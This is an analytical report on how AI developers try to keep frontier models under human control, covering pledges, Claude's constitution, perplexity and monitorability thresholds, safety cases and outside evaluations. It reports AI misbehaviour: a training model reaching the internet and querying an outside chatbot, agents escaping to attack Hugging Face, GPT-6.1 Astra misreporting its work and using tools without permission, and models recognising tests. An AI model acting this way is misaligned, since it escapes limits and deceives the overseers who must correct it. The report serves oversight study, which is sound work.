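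Engineers can apply this kind of limit now by withholding tools and permissions, and it doesn't require anyone to compare human and machine intelligence. But customers pay for agents that can do many different jobs with little supervision, and a general model can become fairly autonomous as soon as someone gives it the tools. Suleyman described a direction for Microsoft's research but didn't set a limit that outsiders could see the company break.

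### Limits on speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers could slow down to give people more time to understand each new system, even without agreement on how capable AI should become. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

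Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It can't take the other two without competitors and governments, so the essay commits it to little more than asking for their cooperation. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but Amodei had not specified a pace, so no later release could clearly violate one. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies kept releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

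Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment, Business Standard reports. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

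Amodei described the wait as an initial measure to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Some evidence suggests that this process has begun to matter. METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and pointed to AI assistance in development as one cause.

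Researchers can presumably keep using the old model during the wait, so how much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model would make capability research 20% faster, researchers using it for 14 days would do the equivalent of 16.8 days' work at the old speed. With the old model they do 14 days' work, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 14 days. The wait therefore slows Anthropic very little when self-improvement is weak and much more when it is strong, which is sensible for a measure meant to slow self-improvement.

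It is unclear whether 14 days is long enough to learn anything. Evaluators could run many tests in that time, but they would miss a fault that only shows up in the next model's behavior. The company can also use the model for other work during the wait, including safety research. Business Standard's account describes no outside party responsible for confirming when the 14 days began or what researchers did during them. The six-week delay is even harder to check, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started.

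At a meeting with King Charles III in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a coordinated pause and argued that each company is responsible for deploying its models safely, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Days later he said that if developers couldn't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Huang's position would work if each company could withstand the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI disputes this, citing its own pause in training and evaluation that September. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

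### What the model itself must accept

Limits on capability and speed restrain the developer, but Anthropic also tries to make the model accept human control, mainly through a document it calls Claude's constitution. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers the general-purpose models that the public can use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

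Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. If such oversight conflicts with Claude's own ethical judgment, oversight generally comes first. Claude should not deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, secretly perform below its ability, copy itself to other machines, or resist shutdown and retraining.

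Accepting human control doesn't require Claude to obey every instruction. Claude can voice disagreement with Anthropic and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resort to sabotage. In the simulated drought, a model that followed the constitution could have refused the board's order but should not have gone to the press. Anthropic asks Claude to rule out almost all unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because it doesn't yet trust the model's judgment enough and society has no established way to handle such reports.

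The machine in the off-switch game stops deferring once it is confident enough that the person is wrong, but Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight even when Claude is sure of its own judgment. A model with bad values might be just as sure, and people can't yet reliably tell it apart from a model with good values, so they need both to accept correction.

Anthropic acknowledges that a model might sometimes be right to resist human control, and that the people who overrule it will then do harm. The company accepts that harm so that people can correct a model whose training has gone wrong. This seems the better choice while tests of a model's values remain poor, but the case for it weakens as the tests improve.

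The constitution also gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. If someone steals the model, or a group inside the company tries to train it without authorization, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. The constitution also tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic and its employees, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. Claude's compliance depends on whether the training works.

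That is a big condition. A company can write an excellent constitution and still produce a model that ignores part of it under pressure.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Its exploratory approach is to look for the reasoning skills that a model would need to undermine control. If a model has these skills, the company can use software to monitor its written reasoning for signs that it is undermining control. The company says it is still researching what to do about models whose reasoning can no longer be monitored this way.

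This approach relies less on trusting the model than the constitution does, because its protections should work even if training has failed. However, it depends on tests that detect dangerous skills in time and on written reasoning that reveals what the model is actually doing. Google DeepMind runs the process and decides whether the protections are good enough, using safety cases for some of its decisions. If a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with, the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities, which is more than most of these texts provide for when something goes wrong.

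### Who answers for the result

The Dumfries House Principles are mostly about responsibility. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that King Charles gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 and urged them to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed the principles in confidential talks and published them on December 4. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors.

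The ten principles unveiled by King Charles III and tech leaders include the statement that "AI is an essential engine of human progress" and the view that AI can and should expand education for the young and the disadvantaged. The one closest to human control is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", as listed in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* presents this as a requirement that humans always be in control of the technology. The original wording is weaker, because a hospital director, for example, can be accountable for a diagnostic system without being able to tell when it is wrong.

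The text under the headings is more specific. When AI helps make a decision with very serious effects, for example in medicine, the courts or schools, anyone affected should be able to appeal to a person, according to Thesis9, which relays a report by Politico. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a passage stating that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This places at least some responsibility on a system's designers, a responsibility that the Joint Committee on Human Rights found lacking in British law.

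Freedom Bunker reports a stricter rule, which requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, and to do more than give ceremonial approval. Freedom Bunker is a weak source for the exact terms, although Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also reports that humans should keep responsibility for decisions with the greatest consequences. If the rule does exclude ceremonial approval, it is probably the most useful one in the document, because it would not allow an official to see "reject" on a screen and agree nearly every time.

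The principles are voluntary. Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that there are no penalties and that no body checks whether companies comply. According to Freedom Bunker, the companies haven't formally signed the principles, whereas six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord in September. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies showed their support by helping with the draft and attending the reception at Buckingham Palace.

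Thesis9 argues that the principles still have some value because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote them back at a company. This is true of the specific parts. If a company removed every route to a human appeal, critics could point out that this plainly contradicts its principles, but it is hard to imagine what would contradict a claim as broad as AI being an engine of progress.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement that engineers now had to put the principles into practice. In his view, this includes making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and being equipped to intervene when something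 goes wrong.

### Checks and consequences

The next table compares the texts with the four conditions of human control. "None stated" means the text names no checker or no consequence, although a law or contract might still provide one.

| Text | Condition of control | What it requires | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Our principles* | Setting goals, for society as a whole | Democratic decisions about AI; openness when OpenAI changes its principles | None stated | None stated |
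| OpenAI, *Built for broad benefit* | Setting goals and correcting systems, including those that do AI research | Systems stay subject to human control | None stated; it wants an international body to coordinate developers | None stated |
| OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future* | Setting limits; seeing and understanding | Limits on intelligence relative to people; safeguards before each threshold | None stated | None stated |
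| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Setting limits | Systems that serve particular human purposes with limited autonomy | None stated | None stated |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Seeing and understanding; correcting in time | Embedded evaluators, coordination on pace, global cooperation | Embedded evaluators, for Anthropic's own part | None stated |
| Anthropic's measures of November 30 | Correcting in time, for successor models | A delay of at least six weeks; a 14-day wait before capability research | Anthropic | None stated |
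| Claude's constitution | Stopping and correcting without resistance | Claude doesn't undermine oversight but may refuse openly | Anthropic, and anyone who tests the model | Anthropic can retrain the model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Seeing and understanding; stopping | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and protections against them | Google DeepMind | The company can withhold a model and aims to inform governments of serious risks |
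| Dumfries House Principles | Answering for the result | Human accountability for the gravest decisions | Nobody | No penalty |

The right-hand columns are the sparsest. Some gaps are unavoidable, since a company can hardly fine itself and a list of penalties doesn't belong in a statement of values. But a company could name an outside checker, publish the date a waiting period begins, or say in advance which project it will stop if it misses a requirement.

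### How long a commitment lasts

Anthropic once promised to pause training more powerful models if capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. The promise was in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which grouped models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The promise was unusual because it specified when it would apply and required the company to give something up.

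Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, until version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on openness, with Anthropic publishing a roadmap of its planned safety work and regular risk reports on its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was hard to tell when the pledge applied. The strongest safeguards in the old policy, such as security against the best-resourced government hackers,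 might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help. Anthropic had also hoped its example would encourage regulation, but governments had done less than it expected.

These are serious reasons, and the one about competitors closely resembles the argument OpenAI made for shared standards nine months later. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The pledge reassured people because it seemed to commit the company to stopping even when that would hurt its business. A rule that applies only when the company has a significant lead requires a pause only when pausing would hurt the company least. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

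Anthropic changed the text openly and explained why, so outsiders at least knew that they could no longer count on a pause. A defender of the change could say, with some justification, that an honest weak policy is better than a strong one that the company would break when it applied. But the episode shows that a company can lawfully end a voluntary commitment by rewriting it, and that the people who decide on the rewrite are the ones who would bear the burden of keeping the commitment. Google DeepMind built a similar exit into its framework in February 2025 by saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

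Although the pledge was no longer in force, Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run in November. OpenAI's pause in September didn't depend on such a pledge either. Companies can therefore slow down without a formal promise, and critics who expected Anthropic never to stop again were too pessimistic. However, each company's leaders chose when to slow down and could choose when to resume. A planned six-week delay is also a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, so it isn't good evidence that a company would accept one.

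Amodei no longer thinks voluntary promises are enough for some of the risks. According to Business Standard, he called in a June 2026 essay for mandatory testing, external assessments and government powers to restrict dangerous deployments.

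## Deciding when a more capable model may be built or used

A developer's promise to keep people in control restricts it only if it states beforehand which test results would make it stop building or using a model. This takes a way to measure what a model can do, a threshold to compare the result with, a rule requiring evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and someone to make the decision.

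On paper, company safety frameworks include tests of a model's abilities and conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fall short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes tests that should bring out a model's full abilities, typically run during training and both before and after release.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. It includes the last because AI that improves AI could create new challenges for human control.

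OpenAI compares a model's abilities in each area with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No single test score corresponds to this ability, so someone has to judge whether a model that succeeds against practice targets could do the same to real ones. A poor result may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities.

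OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the High capability level, and also during development for those that reach Critical. The earlier requirement makes sense because a Critical model could attack other systems from the company's own research computers before it is deployed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then recommends deployment, more tests or stronger protections. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

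The leaders who decide therefore run the company that wants to sell the model. A clear threshold makes it harder for them to approve a model without proper scrutiny, but they still have to use judgment. In its November 30 essay, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI concedes that interpreting even standards that all developers would share "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

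### Perplexity

Tests for specific dangers miss dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI therefore wants to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, which can be measured without guessing the dangers in advance.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, testers take text that the model hasn't trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

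PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token i given the earlier tokens)).

This is the same as multiplying the N probabilities together, taking the Nth root and dividing 1 by the result. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. They multiply to 0.01, and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty was about that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. These multiply to 0.04, and the perplexity falls to 2.24. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

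OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, which would be 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published figures for its models in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. The table converts some of them to ordinary perplexity and to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the right token.

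| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Transformative, but unknown |

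These small differences compound with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 would assign the right text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 would.

Pachocki's argument starts from his belief that pre-training creates most of a model's intelligence, and that later training and prompting bring out abilities the model already has. As perplexity falls, new abilities appear that nobody predicted. Ordinary benchmarks go out of date as models improve, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models and still finds it useful.

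He worries about what will happen when AI systems start to improve pre-training. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

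The mathematical results are striking, but they are a weak basis for a forecast about pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that mathematicians can check a proof without running anything, while a new training method may need a long and expensive experiment. He attributes the steep fall in the perplexity of OpenAI's models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

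Pachocki's proposal has some of the same gaps as the November 30 essay. It sets no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone either. Pachocki doesn't propose the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as a first limit, though it would be an obvious place for one because he expects both new abilities and worse alignment auditing there.

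### What perplexity misses

The score depends on the text used to test the model. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on little code would score badly on this text, however well it understood everything else. Pachocki himself says that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

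The score also depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. In the first example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.01. If another tokenizer divided the same text into two tokens instead of four, and the probability stayed the same, the perplexity would be 10 instead of 3.16. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of tokens, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

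Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare their models directly. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Suleyman's report that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. That put it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the test text is internal code, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

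A binding limit would make this problem worse. Companies normally want low perplexity, but a company close to the limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. It could choose a text that its model predicts badly, or train a little less on material that resembles the test. For the limit to be credible, someone outside the company would have to choose the text and run the test.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pre-training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Most of the difference came from later training, including reinforcement learning that taught the models to reason at length. A 2023 agreement among developers to stop slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

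Tools and computing time cause the same problem. A model that answers in one second has the same perplexity as an identical model that works on a problem for a week, runs code and searches for information. Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This is a good reason to use other tests as well, as he proposes. Perplexity still has some use, because a sharp fall could be a sign that a developer's old tests may miss something new.

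Perplexity does not directly measure whether people can control a model. One company could train a base model to admit its mistakes while another trained the same base model to hide them, and both models would have the same base-model perplexity. OpenAI's proposed standards therefore need a second measurement, and OpenAI suggests starting with monitorability.

### Monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) assesses monitorability by how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior. The monitor, often another AI model, reads the commands the monitored model runs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Cheating is easier to detect if the model writes that it is going to cheat.

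In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions warned that this view into a model's reasoning might not last (reported in Crouse, 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). They asked developers to consider how their training choices affected it and to develop standard ways to measure it.

One way to test a monitor is to collect runs in which testers already know whether the model misbehaved, and measure how often the monitor is right. Suppose the model cheated in 100 runs and worked honestly in another 100. With access to the model's reasoning and actions, the monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs and five of the honest ones. With access to the actions alone, it flags 60 of the cheating runs and the same number of honest ones as before. The written reasoning therefore helped it catch 30 more cheating runs. The false alarms matter too, because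 a monitor that flagged every run would catch all the cheating but wouldn't help testers tell it from honest work.

A rule could then require a developer to catch, for example, 95% of the cheating with no more than 1% false alarms. But passing would depend on the monitor as well as the model, so a developer could pass by building a better monitor. That would be progress, though comparing companies would require knowing which monitors they used. The test would also have to include the kinds of misbehavior that matter in practice, and the worst ones may be too rare to have provided many examples.

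OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than its predecessors but is harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Better behavior doesn't necessarily make up for worse monitoring. If an older model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, 10 go undetected. If a newer model misbehaves in only 50 of 10,000 runs but the monitor catches half of them, 25 go undetected. The developer sees fewer alerts and might reasonably conclude that safety is improving, even though more than twice as much misbehavior goes undetected.

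### Safety cases

Measurements need an argument to connect them to a decision, and a safety case is such an argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

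In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, The Tribune reported. Later that month, OpenAI published its first guidelines for making such a case, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

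The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that an agent can't alter. A live monitor should be able to alert someone and pause the run automatically. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition at which the model can't progress further.

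A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions the evidence depends on. The next table shows what part of a safety case for a training run might look like, using safeguards that OpenAI has described.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the live internet | OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out of the test environment and failed | The real environment is set up like the tested one, and the model in training is no better at escaping |
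| If it gets out, a monitor will notice quickly | The monitor raised an alert when OpenAI replayed an earlier escape | The next escape will look enough like the last one |
| People can stop the run before serious harm | A stop command takes effect within 35 seconds | Serious harm takes longer than noticing, reviewing and stopping |

The assumptions are the most useful part for a reviewer, because a case with excellent evidence still fails if an assumption is false. On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access because DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, was misconfigured. The model then queried an outside chatbot. Any claim that it couldn't reach the internet was wrong, however thoroughly OpenAI had tested the rest of the environment.

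The monitoring worked better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring, it found that the security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitoring because of that attack, so the replay is weaker evidence than the September alert that the monitoring would catch a different kind of escape.

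In response to the September breach, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The pause is better evidence of control than the alert alone, because people acted on the warning and stopped work the company wanted to continue.

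By November, OpenAI had put part of its proposal into practice. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that researchers must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue and can cut off model output within 35 seconds of a stop request. If Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests. This is a considerable improvement on a document that researchers don't have to read before starting a job. However, the 35 seconds begin only after a monitor or a person has decided to stop the job, and the rule's protection depends on how hard it is to get a safety case approved.

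The September guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment, or pre-training, which Pachocki expects to produce the most surprising abilities. In November, OpenAI said it now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI's own people carry out the checks at all of these stages.

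### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The possibility alone was enough to trigger the rule, as it should be if crossing the threshold is dangerous and the tests are uncertain.

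Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a wider slowdown that month. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. The expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

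OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing it two days later. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, and the public version would refuse advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

This was consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which requires sufficient safeguards at the Critical level but doesn't forbid release. It also shows a weakness in any threshold that a developer measures by testing a finished model's abilities. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI found out that Astra might be one only after building much of it. Pachocki's proposal might help because a developer can track perplexity during pre-training, before the later training that brings out many of a model's skills.

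Restricted access mainly protects against customers who would misuse Astra. It protects much less against the model overstepping its instructions while working for an approved customer. OpenAI's monitors are supposed to catch that behavior, but Astra is harder to monitor, so a strict monitorability requirement might have delayed its release. Almost three months later, OpenAI proposed making monitorability the first criterion, so it hasn't yet had to apply that rule to a model it wanted to sell.

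### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns in internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

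OpenAI rejected GPT-6 Astra's successor because it behaved worse. A capability threshold does not explain the decision, since Astra was already on the market with Critical cyber abilities. Perplexity would not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future GPT-6 models, so it evidently thinks that different training could make an acceptable product from a base with the same perplexity.

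The decision was also unrelated to the September training pause, which happened at about the same time. OpenAI told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models it had stopped training.

OpenAI deserves credit for withholding the model and explaining why. But the case is a fairly easy test of its willingness to give up revenue for safety. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but OpenAI's monitors could barely follow.

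For both models, OpenAI cited evidence from its own tests and decided for itself how to respond. Outsiders can use Jain's account to judge the company's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would need the test results or the model itself to judge whether the problem was as bad as she described or whether later versions have fixed it.

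## How an outside evaluation is carried out

Outsiders can test a developer's model themselves before its release, review the developer's written argument that its models are safe enough, or, after something has gone wrong, reconstruct the incident from the developer's records. These are all better ways to check a developer's claims than reading interviews with its staff. They use different evidence, so a good result from one does little to predict what the others would find.

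| | Test before release | Review of a written argument | Investigation of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator receives | A version of the model | The developer's risk report, sometimes with the evidence behind it | Logs, transcripts and answers from staff |
| What the evaluator does | Sets tasks and scores the attempts | Checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Works out what happened and why |
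| What the evaluator produces | An estimate of what the model can do | An opinion on the argument | An account of the failure |
| What it reveals about control | Whether people know what the system can do | Whether the case for the safeguards holds together | Which conditions of control failed in practice |

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sorts of task. The simpler ones were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

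Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

Long chains of steps are hard because small failure rates compound. If every step were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the number of completed attacks, and a test of single skills could easily miss it.

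The instructions and resources that testers give a model also affect the result. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. The model was still getting further as it approached the token limit, so AISI expects it would do better with a larger budget. An evaluator with a tenth of the budget might have judged the same model much less dangerous. An attacker who could afford more tokens could also go beyond AISI's limit.

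Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If AISI had counted only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't get past the first step. Counting steps gives evaluators some warning before a model completes its first attack. With only ten attempts, though, the 30% success rate has a wide margin of error.

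The simulated network was also an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

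The model's failures are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The warning proved justified when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

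A company that cited the first test of "Cooling Tower" as evidence of safety would therefore have relied on an outdated result, even though the model's name hadn't changed. An evaluator needs to report which checkpoint it tested and the token budget it allowed, and to test again when either changes.

Anthropic limited access to the model. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

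This fits what AISI found, but it doesn't show that AISI's test changed Anthropic's plans. Amodei doesn't mention the test when he explains the delay, and AISI had no power to hold up the release. More plausibly, the test gave partners and the public independent confirmation of a danger Anthropic already took seriously.

The test helped people understand what the model could do, which they need to know to set sensible limits on its use. It provided no evidence about whether people could stop the model. It also couldn't show whether the model would attack anything unasked, because AISI had told it to attack. A model could finish three attempts out of ten whether it never exceeds its instructions or often does.

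### A risk report and its reviewers

A developer that wants to show that the overall risk is low has to combine many test results with evidence about training, monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains a section of more than 65 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the danger that a model with bad aims does serious harm in important work. The section makes eight claims:

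1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills to do harm without people noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and that Anthropic has missed.
4. The expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
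5. Safeguards are likely to prevent or limit a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to do the same for hidden misalignment of the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

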